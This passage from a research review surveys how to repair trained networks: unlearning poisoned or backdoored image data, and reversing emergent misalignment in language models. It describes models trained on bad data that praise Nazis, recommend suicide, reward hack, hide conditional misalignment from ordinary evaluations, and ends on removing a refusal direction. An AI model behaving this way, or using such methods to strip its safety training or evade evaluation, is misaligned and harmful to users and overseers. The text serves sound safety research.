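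SSD did not help with the swapped classes at any discovery rate. To find out why, Goel and colleagues examined the ratios $F_{f,i}/F_{D,i}$. A few parameters had ratios as high as 800 for the trigger, but none reached 200 for the swapped classes. The trigger seems to depend on a few parameters that ordinary images hardly use, while the confusion between cats and dogs probably involves many parameters that the network also needs to recognize animals. Even when used against the trigger, SSD lowered accuracy on unaffected CIFAR-10 images by about 9 percentage points on average.

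Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup (2024), in *Potion*, reduced this damage in two ways, one of which was to change how importance is measured. They suspected that SSD sometimes estimates a useful parameter's importance on the training data as almost zero, which makes its ratio enormous and causes SSD to shrink it. Potion instead measures importance by how much a parameter affects the size of the network's output, which produces fewer extreme values.

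Potion also sets the threshold automatically. It starts with a high $\alpha$ and lowers it step by step, checking each time how often the network still gives the attacker's label to the identified poisoned images. The search stops when this rate falls below 20% of its original level. The rate should not reach zero, because about a tenth of the poisoned images actually belong to class 0, the attacker's label, and only a damaged network would label them as anything else.

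In tests on CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100, with discovery rates from 10% to 100%, Potion restored accuracy on triggered images to 93.7% of what retraining on fully clean data would give. SSD reached 83.4%, retraining without the identified images 40.7%, and the unrepaired networks 18.2%. With only one poisoned image to work from, Potion still reached 68%, though results varied widely between tests. Potion lowered accuracy on ordinary images by an average of 1.4 points, compared with 5.7 for SSD.

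### Three levels of regularity

Goel and colleagues varied the discovery rate but did not treat regularity as a separate variable. Schoepf and colleagues varied both in the study that introduced REM. They corrupted 1,000 CIFAR-10 images in one of three ways: random wrong labels (low regularity), labels swapped between two classes (medium), or a trigger patch with the label of class 0 (high). This ranking agrees with the consistency score. At each level, they revealed from 10% to 100% of the corrupted images in steps of 10%, for a total of 30 tasks.

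Each repaired network received a "healed" score, the share of the corrupted training images it labels correctly, and a "utility" score, its accuracy on clean test images. The overall score is their product, because a method could otherwise score well by destroying the network or leaving it alone. The table gives averages over the whole map for ResNet-9, a small image network, at half its usual capacity. The last column gives the product at full capacity.

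| Method | What it does | Healed (%) | Utility (%) | Product (%) | Product, full capacity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | Redirects the fault into added neurons, then discards them | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 59.7 |
| Negative preference optimization (NPO) | A more stable version of gradient ascent | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 47.2 |
| Gradient ascent | Trains the network to do worse on the forget set's labels | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 44.2 |
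| Example-tied dropout alone | Limits memorization during the original training | 57.0 | 88.0 | 50.1 | – |
| Retraining | Starts again without the forget set | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 40.4 |
| SCRUB | Moves away from the old answers on the forget set and toward them on the retain set | 47.1 | 90.7 | 42.7 | 24.6 |
| Bad Teacher | Makes answers on the forget set random | 46.2 | 90.2 | 41.6 | 28.4 |
| Potion | Shrinks parameters specific to the forget set | 49.4 | 53.1 | 36.2 | 37.1 |
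| No unlearning | Leaves the network as it is | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 13.8 |

These averages don't show most of the pattern. Potion is excellent at removing the trigger, but it ranks near the bottom because it fails almost everywhere else on the map.

### Why each method fails where it does

Retraining does worst on the most regular fault. Suppose the developer has found 500 of the 1,000 corrupted images. If the labels are random, the retrained network handles those 500 like new images and gets about 90% of them right. It memorizes wrong labels for many of the other 500, but those errors don't spread to other images. If the fault is a trigger, the network learns the whole rule from the remaining 500 images and mislabels the found ones too. Retraining therefore improves in proportion to the share of corrupted images found when the labels are random, but with a trigger it scores near the bottom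 of the scale until the developer has found almost all of them.

SCRUB has the same weakness, since it alternates between the forget set and a contaminated retain set. Bad Teacher has the further problem that it teaches random answers rather than correct ones. The number of classes also matters. On a medical dataset with two classes, Goel and colleagues found that SCRUB removed a trigger well even at low discovery rates, because ruling out the wrong label leaves only the right one. With ten classes, nine labels remain, so ruling out the wrong one does not identify the right one.

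Potion fails in the opposite case, when the forget set has low regularity. It assumes that the whole set depends on a small group of parameters, which is plausible for a trigger but not for 1,000 unrelated mistakes. It keeps shrinking parameters until the network forgets the set, and by then the network is ruined, with an average utility of 53%.

*Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?* (Maini, Mozer and colleagues, 2023) found that individual mistakes can be localized to a few neurons. Switching off about 5 neurons, on average, was enough to change a network's answer on a mislabeled image, compared with about 16 for a correctly labeled one. But the neurons were scattered over many layers. If each mistake depends on its own few neurons, a method that looks for one location shared by all mistakes will not find one, so this finding may be compatible with the previous one.

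Gradient ascent also does worse on irregular faults. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the information is distributed over too many parameters to erase without damage. A related explanation in *Ascent Fails to Forget* (2025) is that a randomly chosen forget set is statistically very similar to the data the network should keep. A high discovery rate doesn't remove all these differences. In *MUBox* (2025), the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type of attack even though the developer had identified all the poisoned data.

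### How REM works

REM is meant to handle the full range of cases with one method and one group of settings. It assumes that any repair using the retain set will bring some of the corruption back, and it is designed to control where in the network that corruption goes. The method has four steps.

1. **Expand.** It adds new neurons with random starting values to each layer of the trained network.
2. **Remove.** It applies NPO to the original neurons, using only the forget set, until they give the corrupted labels less than 20% of the time. This damages the network's ordinary abilities, but no undiscovered example can interfere.
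3. **Repair and redirect.** It trains the enlarged network on all the data, corrupted images included. Every image passes through all the original neurons but through only a fixed 20% of the new ones. Ordinary images each get their own random selection, while all the images in the forget set share one selection. NPO continues on the original neurons, which makes it hard for the fault to return there, so the shared selection becomes a channel for it.
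4. **Drop.** It discards the added neurons.

Each undiscovered image also passes through a random selection of new neurons, so on average only a fifth of them belong to the channel. If the fault is a trigger, the model can reuse the rule already in the channel for these images. Clean images also pass through part of the channel, but the original neurons already hold most of what is needed to process them.

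Schoepf and colleagues tested whether the redirection works as intended, using the trigger task with half of the poison identified. Before the repair, the network gave the attacker's label on 99% of the poisoned images. After five rounds of training, the original neurons alone gave that label on about 10%, which is chance level, while the enlarged network still had the fault.

However, redirection may not account for most of REM's advantage. A variant that replaced the redirection step with fine-tuning on the retain set still scored 69.8, compared with 73.4 for the full method and 56.4 for NPO alone. The selections are also far from ideal. The method did somewhat better when the researchers identified every corrupted image for it during selection.

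### Undiscovered examples of a regular fault

Regularity therefore lets Potion repair a network from a few examples, but it also lets a few missed examples undo a repair that uses the retain set. The missed examples need not be a large share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) describes fine-tuning a language model on 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 clean examples mixed with poisoned ones. In all three cases, the attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples. If the same held for a developer who had found 90% of 1,000 poisoned examples, the remaining 100 would be enough to pass that rate, however much clean data surrounded them. The number needed depends on the training settings, though, and with the smallest dataset it fell from 90 to 20 as the learning rate rose.

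Clean data can even make the problem worse. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a small set of poisoned examples may fail to install a backdoor by itself, but install one reliably when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The poisoned examples alone are consistent with the bad behavior belonging either to the trigger or to the task in general, and the clean examples rule out the second possibility. The effect appeared in language models and in an image classifier. A retain set that contains a few missed poisoned examples is the same kind of mixture.

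The developer can also use regularity to find the missed examples, which isn't possible when the mislabels are random. *Two Sides of the Same Coin* (2026) describes a method that strengthens a backdoor over several rounds while making the network forget its ordinary task. The resulting network fits poisoned images much better than clean ones, so its errors help separate the two. The division becomes stable after about ten rounds, but some clean images still look like poisoned ones.

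### Irregular faults without any examples

A developer can reduce some irregular faults before finding any instances of them. A network has to memorize each random mislabel separately, so anything that makes memorization harder reduces the damage. In the REM study, halving the capacity of ResNet-9 raised the unrepaired network's healed score from 15% to 35%, while utility fell by only about one point.

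Example-tied dropout, which Maini and colleagues invented, does this more directly. It divides each layer into general neurons and memorization neurons. The general neurons are active for every training image, while each image activates only its own small, fixed set of memorization neurons. Patterns that many images share tend to end up in the general neurons, and the peculiarities of one image tend to end up in that image's memorization neurons. After training, the developer switches off all the memorization neurons.

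Maini and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the labels randomly changed. Switching off the special neurons cut the share of wrong labels the network reproduced from 99.3% to 3.1% and raised its accuracy on new images from 79.3% to 82.7%. A network of the same reduced size that never had the special neurons still fitted 99.8% of the wrong labels, so the separation matters more than the smaller size. But switching the neurons off also lowered accuracy on correctly labeled training images from 99.9% to 90.8%. Most of the images the network newly got wrong were ambiguous, mislabeled in the original dataset, or unusual. Feldman's theory predicts that preventing memorization causes errors on the unusual ones.

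In the REM study, example-tied dropout without any unlearning scored 50.1, slightly more than retraining, which had between 100 and 1,000 corrupted examples to remove. This result came entirely from the less regular faults. Neither example-tied dropout nor lower capacity had much effect on the trigger, because a network learns a patch that always appears with one label the same way it learns any other useful feature, such as the shape of a stop sign. Example-tied dropout also has to be in place before training begins, so it can't help a developer who already has a faulty model.

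Combining it with REM didn't raise the average score. The healed score rose from 81.2% to 83.3%, mainly through gains on less regular faults at low discovery rates, but utility fell from 90.5% to 88.1%.

### Is regularity really the cause?

The REM study uses only one task for each level of regularity, and the tasks differ in other ways. The trigger changes the image as well as the label, while the other two corruptions change only labels. A patch is also a separate object that a network can learn to ignore, whereas cats and dogs share most of their features. Potion may therefore succeed on the trigger because the patch is easy to separate from the rest of the image, and regularity may matter less than it seems to. A better test would keep the kind of corruption fixed. For example, researchers could put one patch on all 1,000 images, then ten different patches on 100 images each, then a different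 patch on every image, with a different target label for each patch.

Schoepf, Foster and Brintrup came closest to such an experiment by testing Potion on three kinds of trigger. They used a vision transformer, a larger type of network, and Imagenette, a set of larger photographs in ten classes. A patch in a fixed corner and a faint wave pattern over the whole image are both highly regular, since every poisoned image has the same trigger and the same wrong label. Yet Potion healed 97% with the patch and only 81% with the wave. With one example, the figures were 72% and 24%. They suspect that the wave is harder to remove because it blends into the image. This supports the view that separability matters independently of regularity.

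With a patch in a randomly chosen corner, Potion healed 98% when given at least 10% of the poisoned images, but a single image had no effect. This may be because one image shows the patch in only one of the four corners. The attack was also weaker to begin with, since the unrepaired network already classified 56% of the triggered images correctly.

Irregular faults may be easier to correct than the REM study suggests. Mozafari, Wani and colleagues (2025), in *Subtract the Corruption*, repaired networks without using any of the original corrupted images. Their method, CUTS, takes a small set of new images, corrupts them in the suspected way, and briefly trains the faulty network on them to make the fault worse. It then subtracts a multiple of the resulting change from the original parameters:

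$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}=\theta_{\text{faulty}}-\alpha\,(\theta_{\text{worse}}-\theta_{\text{faulty}}).$$

One experiment tested the method on CLIP, a large network already trained on many images, after fine-tuning it on CIFAR-10 with 60% of the labels randomly changed. The method raised accuracy on clean test images from 51.9% to 91.8%, compared with 98.4% for a network fine-tuned only on the clean images. The new random labels gave no information about the old ones, so the method could not have corrected the mistakes one by one. Memorizing wrong labels seems to move a network's parameters in a common direction, whichever labels they are. If so, the mistakes can have a fairly regular overall effect on the network even when they can't be predicted from each other.

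This result is limited to overall accuracy under heavy noise, whereas the healed score covers only the mislabeled images. The result also depends on the earlier training. Across the label-noise tests, CUTS closed about 69% of the gap to a clean network with CLIP, but only about 35% with networks that started from random parameters, as those in the REM study did.

The same experiments separate regularity from coverage better than the REM study does. Mozafari and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning on a small set of clean, correctly labeled images. This raised accuracy from 51.9% to 94.2% under the 60% random noise but left a trigger's ASR at 100%. The less regular fault was easier to correct because clean images cover ordinary inputs and none of them contains the trigger. CUTS used new images that did contain the trigger, and it almost eliminated the attack. Potion also had access to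 the trigger, but it reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy to about 10% when a tenth of the training data was poisoned. A method can therefore fail even when the fault is regular and the trigger is covered.

In the REM study, REM came first in every reported comparison, but the order of the other methods also depended on the setting. With 100 corrupted images from Imagenette, SCRUB came second and gradient ascent fell below Potion. In another CIFAR-10 experiment, where each image used fewer of the added neurons, Potion came second with 67.7. On a dataset of house numbers, a small vision transformer scored 51.0 without any repair because it had learned fewer of the irregular faults. REM's lead over gradient ascent there shrank to about 6 points.

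All the networks in the REM study are tiny compared with a language model, and they output one of ten labels instead of text. The healed score also measures only a network's behavior immediately after the repair, so a high score could mean that the unwanted behavior was removed or only suppressed.

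## Can a harmful persona be reversed with a few hundred examples?

A fault can spread much further in a language model than in an image classifier. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The training data were all about code, but the resulting model also praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

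Emergent misalignment is a good test of regularity because its instances look unlike each other. Someone who saw only a flawed web form written by a model would probably not predict that the same model would praise Nazis. But if both behaviors have a common cause inside the network, correcting some instances should also correct the rest.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect and also found it after training models on wrong answers in eight other subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money by suggesting bank robbery, a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting. They measured misalignment by asking each model 44 open-ended questions of this kind and having a second model count the answers that showed malicious intent or promoted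 illegal or unethical acts.

The effect also appeared with reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own answers and receives only a score for each. A score carries much less information than a written answer, so Wang and colleagues suspect that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already has some representation of it.

Not every model is susceptible. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on the insecure code, and only two, each with more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both of two training runs. Most experiments on smaller models instead use bad medical or financial advice, which has a stronger effect.

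### The toxic persona

Wang and colleagues looked for the common cause with a sparse autoencoder. At each token, a layer of a network produces a long list of numbers $h$, called its activations. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite this list as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h\approx b+\sum_i a_i d_i.$$

Each direction $d_i$ is called a feature, $a_i$ is its strength on that token, and $b$ is a constant. Nearly all the strengths are zero on any one token, so people can often work out what a feature stands for by reading the texts where it is strong. The dictionary for GPT-4o had 2.1 million features.

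The search had four steps.

1. Run the 44 questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and rank the features by how much their average strength rose.
2. Take the 1,000 features that rose most, and steer the original GPT-4o with each of them. Steering means adding a multiple of the direction to the activations at every token, $h\leftarrow h+s\,d_i$.
3. Keep the features that cause the most misalignment when $s$ is positive and reduce it in the misaligned models when $s$ is negative, while no more than 10% of the answers become incoherent.
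4. Read the documents that activate the remaining features most strongly.

Ten features remained. The one with the strongest effect is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) includes a Nazi war criminal and a villain from fan fiction among its examples. The feature is also strongly active on jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) that have the model play a character. Wang and colleagues named this feature the "toxic persona".

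Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers in the style of a comically evil character. Subtracting it from misaligned models reduced their misalignment. OpenAI reports that this almost completely suppressed misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

The change in this one feature also separated every misaligned model in the comparison from every aligned one. Some separation was expected, since the search had selected features that become more active in misaligned models. But Wang and colleagues report that a single misaligned model is enough to find the most relevant features, and that those features then work on the other models. The toxic persona feature also became more active when only 5% of the training answers were bad, even though the 44 questions revealed no misalignment at that level. This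 is one reason for interest in using such features to forecast misalignment.

"Persona" is shorthand here for a small family of related characters that together make up the shared cause. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm, including one that is strongest on long satirical passages of bad advice. Steering with the toxic persona produced more illegal recommendations but no more factual errors, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. Each bad dataset activated its own mixture of features, and no model's pattern of misbehavior matched that of any single feature.

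OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* applies the same search to features that weakened during training on bad advice. The feature that weakened most is strongest on the marker that opens each of the assistant's turns and on explanatory text in a neutral, practical tone. Restoring this "assistant persona" feature brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model, with less than 1% of answers incoherent. Many of the features that repaired misaligned models this way had only a limited ability to misalign the original GPT-4o when subtracted. They seem to protect against misalignment, whereas the toxic persona drives it. If so, a correction can bring back a character the model already had rather than teach good behavior from nothing.

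Other researchers found a shared direction by a simpler method. In *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025), as Wang and colleagues summarize it, Soligo, Turner and colleagues took a misaligned open model and subtracted its average activations on aligned answers from its average activations on misaligned ones:

$$v=\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{misaligned answer}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid\text{aligned answer}].$$

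Adding $v$ to an aligned model's activations made it misaligned. Removing the component along $v$ made many misaligned models more aligned, including models other than the one that supplied $v$. The same group had shown in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) that a tiny change is enough to cause the effect. They added the product of a single column and a single row of numbers to one weight matrix. With various kinds of fine-tuning, they found the effect in models as small as half a billion parameters, and a 14-billion-parameter model gave misaligned answers 40% of the time while remaining 99% coherent.

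### Why training finds the broad fault

A model trained on insecure code could in principle learn only to write insecure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that it changes in other ways too because strengthening a persona makes all the bad answers in the training set more likely at once, which lowers the training loss quickly. Strengthening the persona also strengthens its other habits.

Soligo, Turner and colleagues tested this idea in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026) and found that a model can represent broad and narrow misalignment in different directions, but fine-tuning produces the broad one by default. According to *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026), the broad solution scored better on measures of efficiency and stability. Roughly, it fits the training data with a smaller change to the model, and small disturbances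 to the parameters degrade it less.

Zhang and colleagues tried to reach a narrow solution by changing only the learning rate schedule. They trained a 32-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, using some schedules that fell smoothly and others that rose and fell in cycles. They looked for pairs of runs in which the one with lower training loss also gave better answers on other subjects. The largest such gap shrank as they sampled more answers, so it was probably noise. In most of their experiments, misalignment grew steadily as the training loss fell.

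Schreiber and Goldstein's results seem to conflict with this, because we would expect the easier solution, misalignment, to arrive first. They saved copies of each model during training and found that the models learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. One run of DeepSeek-V3.1, a 671-billion-parameter model, had acquired 93% of the skill after 8 of 40 training steps, before any measurable misalignment. In five of the seven runs that ended in misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it and kept at least 90% of the skill.

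This may be partly because the two groups measured different things. A model's training loss can keep falling after the model has learned to write insecure code reliably, and misalignment may grow during that later phase. The subject probably matters too. Risky financial advice is itself a way of harming the user, so it may be harder than a coding habit to learn without also learning general harmfulness. Schreiber and Goldstein likewise found that training on bad medical advice produced misalignment that was harder to separate from the task.

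However, stopping training early may not leave a model free of misalignment. Under adversarial prompts, an early-stopped DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but an early-stopped Qwen3-235B behaved like the fully trained, misaligned version.

### The reversal

If a correction also takes the easiest route, training on good answers in one subject should improve answers in others, just as training on bad answers makes them worse. Wang and colleagues tested this on the GPT-4o model that had trained on 6,000 examples of insecure code. They fine-tuned one copy on secure code and another on correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, the share of misaligned answers had fallen to 0.1% with secure code (a single ambiguous answer) and 0.5% with health advice.

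Wang and colleagues give the number of repair examples as 120 in their text and 200 in a summary table, but 35 steps of four examples make 140. The 120 probably comes from an earlier point in the same run, since OpenAI's account describes a return to 0% after 30 steps, or 120 examples. By any of these counts, the repair took a small fraction of the data that had caused the fault. If the number is 140, the repair used about one example for every 43 that had caused the fault.

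The health advice test is the more informative of the two because none of its examples involved code. The repair had to generalize from health to all other subjects. In terms of the gradient analysis, the misaligned model answers health questions badly, so training has a large error to correct, and the features behind those bad answers are also active in other contexts.

The reversal was incomplete. On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehavior declined, but some had not returned to their original levels after 180 steps, or 720 examples. The model trained on health advice also remained more likely to write insecure code than the one trained on secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples from the original subject reverse the earlier training, while examples from another subject mainly suppress its spread.

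They also warn that light fine-tuning won't fix every misaligned behavior. For example, one of their models, a version of GPT-4o without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, gave misaligned answers to 7% of the questions, mostly in a few narrow areas. About half of these answers recommended suicide to people who had asked for help with ordinary problems. Fine-tuning on harmless human-written answers sometimes increased the rate of misaligned answers. Across those datasets and others that taught cheating on coding tasks, the rate rose to up to three times its original level, still mostly in the same areas. Good data doesn't automatically restore good behavior when the fault is narrow and the model has not already been trained well as an assistant.

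### Does the correction have to match the fault?

Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) varied the subject of the correction more systematically in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They combined three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (giving advice, tutoring, critiquing and summarizing). For each of the 12 combinations, they wrote 4,100 training prompts, each with a good answer and a bad one. They trained models on the bad answers from one combination and then on the good answers from another.

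Misalignment spread easily to other subjects but less easily to other tasks. For example, a model that had learned to give bad tutoring misbehaved more when tutoring than when writing critiques. But good answers from most of the combinations brought misalignment near zero on a broad set of prompts, whichever task had caused it. This supports the idea that the correction doesn't have to match the fault, though the grid wasn't designed to find the smallest number of examples that works.

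Askin and colleagues found a similar asymmetry when one model learned from another. Misaligned models almost returned to their original behavior after learning from an aligned teacher, whereas aligned models that learned from a misaligned teacher moved only part of the way toward the teacher's behavior. The researchers suggest this may be because all these models had already received extensive safety training. A few hundred examples may therefore be enough only because the model's developers had already used far more to train the character that the examples restore.

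Harsher tests detect more harmful behavior remaining after retraining. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) misaligned three sizes of GPT-4.1 with either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code. They then retrained each model on the same number of correct answers. They tested the models with 320 prompts written to provoke abuse, stereotypes or harmful advice, drew ten answers to each prompt, and kept only the most harmful one. Scores run from 0 (harmless) to 1 (overtly harmful).

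| | Original | Misaligned | Realigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Code, average of three sizes | 0.07 | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Trivia, full-size GPT-4.1 | – | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| Code, smallest GPT-4.1 | – | 0.21 | 0.23 |

Keeping the worst of ten answers magnifies small rates, which is one reason the averages look much worse than the results for GPT-4o. If a model gives a harmful answer with probability $p$, at least one of ten will be harmful with probability $1-(1-p)^{10}$, which is about 40% for $p=0.05$. But the original models score only 0.07 on the same test, so some of the harmful behavior did remain. The full-size model recovered far better than the smaller ones, at least after the trivia training, which is consistent with the idea that a large model has a robust assistant character.

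Vaugrante and colleagues also asked the models about themselves. After realignment, the trivia models' preference for harmful options in hypothetical scenarios fell from 0.92 to 0.09, but their actual harmfulness fell much less. A developer who relied on a model's stated intentions would therefore overestimate how well realignment had worked.

Developers can also correct the training data before a model learns the fault. Epifano (2026), in *Correct, Don't Delete*, mixed bad medical advice with harmless conversations, selected a quarter of the bad examples, and either deleted them or replaced their answers with correct ones. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on the corrected mixture was about a third less misaligned, while deletion had little measurable effect. Paraphrasing the bad answers without changing the advice showed no clear benefit either, so the improvement seems to come from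 the correct content.

As in the image experiments, when only some examples of a regular fault are deleted, the model still learns it from the rest. Correcting those examples helps counteract the rest, because the model also sees good answers to the same kind of question. The gain is much smaller than in Wang and colleagues' experiment, probably because three-quarters of the bad advice is still in the training data. In their experiment, the correction came after the bad training, so it didn't have to compete with bad examples.

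### The effect of answer length

Some of the fastest reversals may be partly an artifact. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, and then on risky advice again. Misalignment dropped sharply within 40 examples of safe advice, and the model then appeared to stay aligned even through the second round of risky advice.

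They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Supervised fine-tuning trains on every token of an answer, so if safe answers were three times as long, 40 of them would contain as much training text as 120 risky ones. A model might also learn to write long, careful answers without changing in any other way, much as a new speaking style can hide a backdoor.

Rao and colleagues report that the rapid realignment largely disappeared when they matched the lengths. However, their results after matching mainly concern whether the realignment lasts. They show that the realigned model could become misaligned again, but this is weak evidence that the repair was superficial unless it happens faster than in a fresh model. They don't give a new count of the examples needed for realignment. The figure of 40 is therefore unreliable, but the experiment doesn't show that the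 true number is in the thousands.

The critique applies most directly to experiments with paired good and bad answers, including the secure-code test on GPT-4o. It is harder to explain all the evidence this way because, for instance, Epifano's paraphrases changed the wording of the bad answers without much benefit. Still, "a few hundred" is a safer summary than "120" until someone repeats the GPT-4o experiment with answers of equal length.

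### Misalignment that needs a cue

The tests so far mostly use plain questions. Dubiński and colleagues put the same questions in contexts that resemble the bad training data, and found what they call conditional misalignment. They suggest that fine-tuning on bad data both shifts the model's general character and creates a tendency tied to features of the training context, such as code templates.

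A small linear model shows what follows from this. Let the strength of the misbehavior be $u+ca$, where $a$ is 1 if a prompt looks like a coding task and 0 if it looks like ordinary chat. The weight $u$ is the general tendency, and $c$ is the extra tendency in coding contexts. Both start at zero, and the insecure code trains the total toward 4. Every insecure example has $a=1$, so gradient descent changes the two weights equally, and each ends at 2. The outcome of a correction then depends on what it contains:

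| Training | $u$ | $c$ | Misbehavior in chat | Misbehavior in coding contexts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code only | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insecure code, then good chat | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Insecure code and good chat mixed together | 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |

Training on good chat removes the general tendency but doesn't change $c$, because $a$ is zero in every example. This may be why GPT-4o still wrote more insecure code after training on health advice than after training on secure code. Mixing good chat with the bad code from the start is worse, because the model can then learn to behave well in chat and badly in code only by putting the whole fault into $c$.

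Dubiński and colleagues tested both designs, and the results differ by a factor of about fifty. In the sequential design, described earlier, GPT-4o still gave misaligned answers 0.41% of the time under a coding prompt after training on 10,000 HHH examples.

That residue is small. The three training runs produced 2,400 answers (100 to each of eight questions per run), so 0.41% is about ten answers, compared with about one without the coding prompt. In one of the models, they came from only two of the eight questions. Still, the residue is probably real. If all the answers were independent, a split as uneven as ten to one in that direction would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. Answers from the same model aren't fully independent, but the pattern also appeared in GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1, and again when the good examples came from a different dataset.

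It is also much smaller than the linear model predicts. After training on a mixture with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 25.0% of the time under the same coding prompt. If the rate after training on only insecure code was at least that high, the HHH data removed about 98% of the conditional misalignment, even though that data did not contain the cue. Real chat and coding prompts share many features, so training on one evidently affects most of what the model does on the other.

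In the mixed design, the researchers trained each model on insecure code and HHH data together. With 20% insecure code, GPT-4o again looked aligned on plain questions, but under the coding prompt 22.3% of its answers were misaligned, as were 31.2% of GPT-4.1's. The HHH data had hidden the misalignment without removing much of it. Even when 90% of the data was insecure code, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers to plain questions were misaligned, so an ordinary evaluation would have missed nearly all of the misalignment.

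The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training data were recipes for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting GPT-4o model gave no misaligned answers to the plain questions, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when a user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip.

Good examples are therefore much more effective after the bad training than during it. The sequential design is the relevant one for a developer who has already found the fault, and its results are encouraging. The mixed design is closer to how faults arise in practice, since bad examples usually enter training among many good ones. A fault that arises this way may be conditional from the start, and the developer's examples would then need to include its cue, as they would for a backdoor. Neither design shows whether a few hundred good examples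 would remove conditional misalignment if they contained the cue.

### More realistic training

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes a case in which more misalignment remained. The models learned to reward hack, which means getting high scores on tasks by cheating, and became broadly misaligned as a result. The researchers then applied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard form of safety training that rewards the kinds of answers people prefer. According to Dubiński and colleagues, the misalignment disappeared on tests that resembled chat, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests of agentic tasks, in which a model carries out a job over several steps.

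The misalignment survived on prompts unlike the chat-like ones used in safety training, so the problem was not a shortage of data in the ordinary sense. Seventy percent is the highest figure across the tests, not an average, but it is far larger than any misalignment that remained after the HHH training of GPT-4o. One possible reason is that the models had learned to cheat while carrying out tasks, which may have tied their misalignment more closely to that setting. Reinforcement learning may also establish a behavior more firmly than a single pass through 6,000 written examples.

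MacDiarmid and colleagues had more success with inoculation prompting, which is used during the training that produces the bad behavior, rather than afterwards. The developer adds an instruction permitting or requesting the behavior to the training prompts, and leaves it out when the model is in use. The model can then learn the behavior as a way of following instructions, so its general character is less likely to change. In their experiments, this reduced emergent misalignment by 75 to 90%.

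However, the added instruction can itself come to trigger the unwanted behavior. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, together with 3,000 ordinary examples. The 90 questions shared an unusual formatting instruction, and when a prompt contained it, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time. Adding "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character" to the training prompts almost eliminated this behavior in most runs. But when a later prompt included the same sentence, the model gave its name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, and even "Never adopt any unexpected characters" often brought the persona back.

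The difference from Anthropic's result may come from how the models were trained. In reinforcement learning, a model learns from its own answers, and MacDiarmid and colleagues' models also wrote out their reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues imitated both conditions by training models on deliberately wrong answers to trivia questions. Under the inoculation prompt, GPT-4.1's misalignment was 21.6% when it learned from another model's wrong answers and 11.6% when it learned from its own. For DeepSeek-V3.1, learning from answers that came with written reasoning reduced misalignment from 18.4% to 3.1%. Training on those answers with the reasoning removed still reduced it to 6.3%.

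## Are harmfulness, sycophancy and deliberate underperformance each removed as a whole?

The emergent misalignment experiments corrected faults that researchers had trained into the models. Developers more often have to correct a model that helps with dangerous requests, agrees with users who are wrong, or deliberately does worse on tests than it could. These faults appear on ordinary prompts, or on prompts that a developer can easily write, so coverage is less of a problem than with a backdoor. How far a correction spreads then depends mainly on whether the instances of a fault share a cause inside the model, as the various kinds of emergent misalignment seem to share the toxic persona.

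### Refusing harmful requests

Developers train chat models to refuse dangerous requests, and harmful compliance is a failure of that training. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues looked for the internal cause of refusals. They subtracted a model's average activations on harmless instructions from its average activations on harmful ones and scaled the difference to length 1. They then removed this direction, $r$, from the activations $h$ at every layer and token:

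$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot r)\,r.$$

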